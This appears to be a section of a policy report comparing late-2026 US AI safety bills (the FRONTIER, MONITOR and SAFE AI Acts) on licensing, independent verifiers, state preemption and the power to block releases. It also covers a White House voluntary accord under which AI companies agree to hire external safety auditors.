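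In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for more than disclosure. They wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The 2026 incidents partly support their argument. Companies disclosed many of the incidents, sometimes after long delays, but few authorities had a duty to act on the information.

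The July version of the FRONTIER Act was an attempted compromise that added licensed verifiers to disclosure. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. It would have stopped states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers, and Trahan's summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A single standard would have saved companies from meeting three sets of deadlines, but it would also have removed the states' rules when the first federal verification report could be two years away.

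### Proposals to block unsafe models

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing stronger measures, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a step the coalition opposed in its letter two days later.

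By early December, three bills in Congress would have given the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and that none would override stronger state laws. The three bills differ mainly in who tests a model and when:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
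- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It also uses independent verifiers.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

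*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. By December it was still a discussion draft, but it was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

If a model needed approval before release, the law could attach the conditions on its test results to that approval. Under Schiff's approach, the approval could record the version, configuration and threat considered, and could lapse without fresh evidence. But the approach could also produce an ordinary licence that stands until an official revokes it. One demanding test would then count as a lasting pass from the day of release. The power to block a release is especially valuable when the developer plans to publish the weights.

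The SAFE AI Act would do more to regulate what happens after a first test, because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but criticise its timing. The emergency power would start almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months, during which developers may release several generations of models.

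The government has meanwhile turned to voluntary commitments. The vice-president presented September's accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is nonbinding, and its first official deadlines were set on 3 December (Political Wire (2026), *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

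If the companies keep to that date, they will have auditors about three months after the accord, far sooner than the July bill would have required verifiers. The accord's auditors could also try out the methods that a later law would need. But they will have no licence that can be revoked and no statutory right to see the records. A company that ignores its auditor's findings will have broken a promise to the White House, which can excuse the breach.
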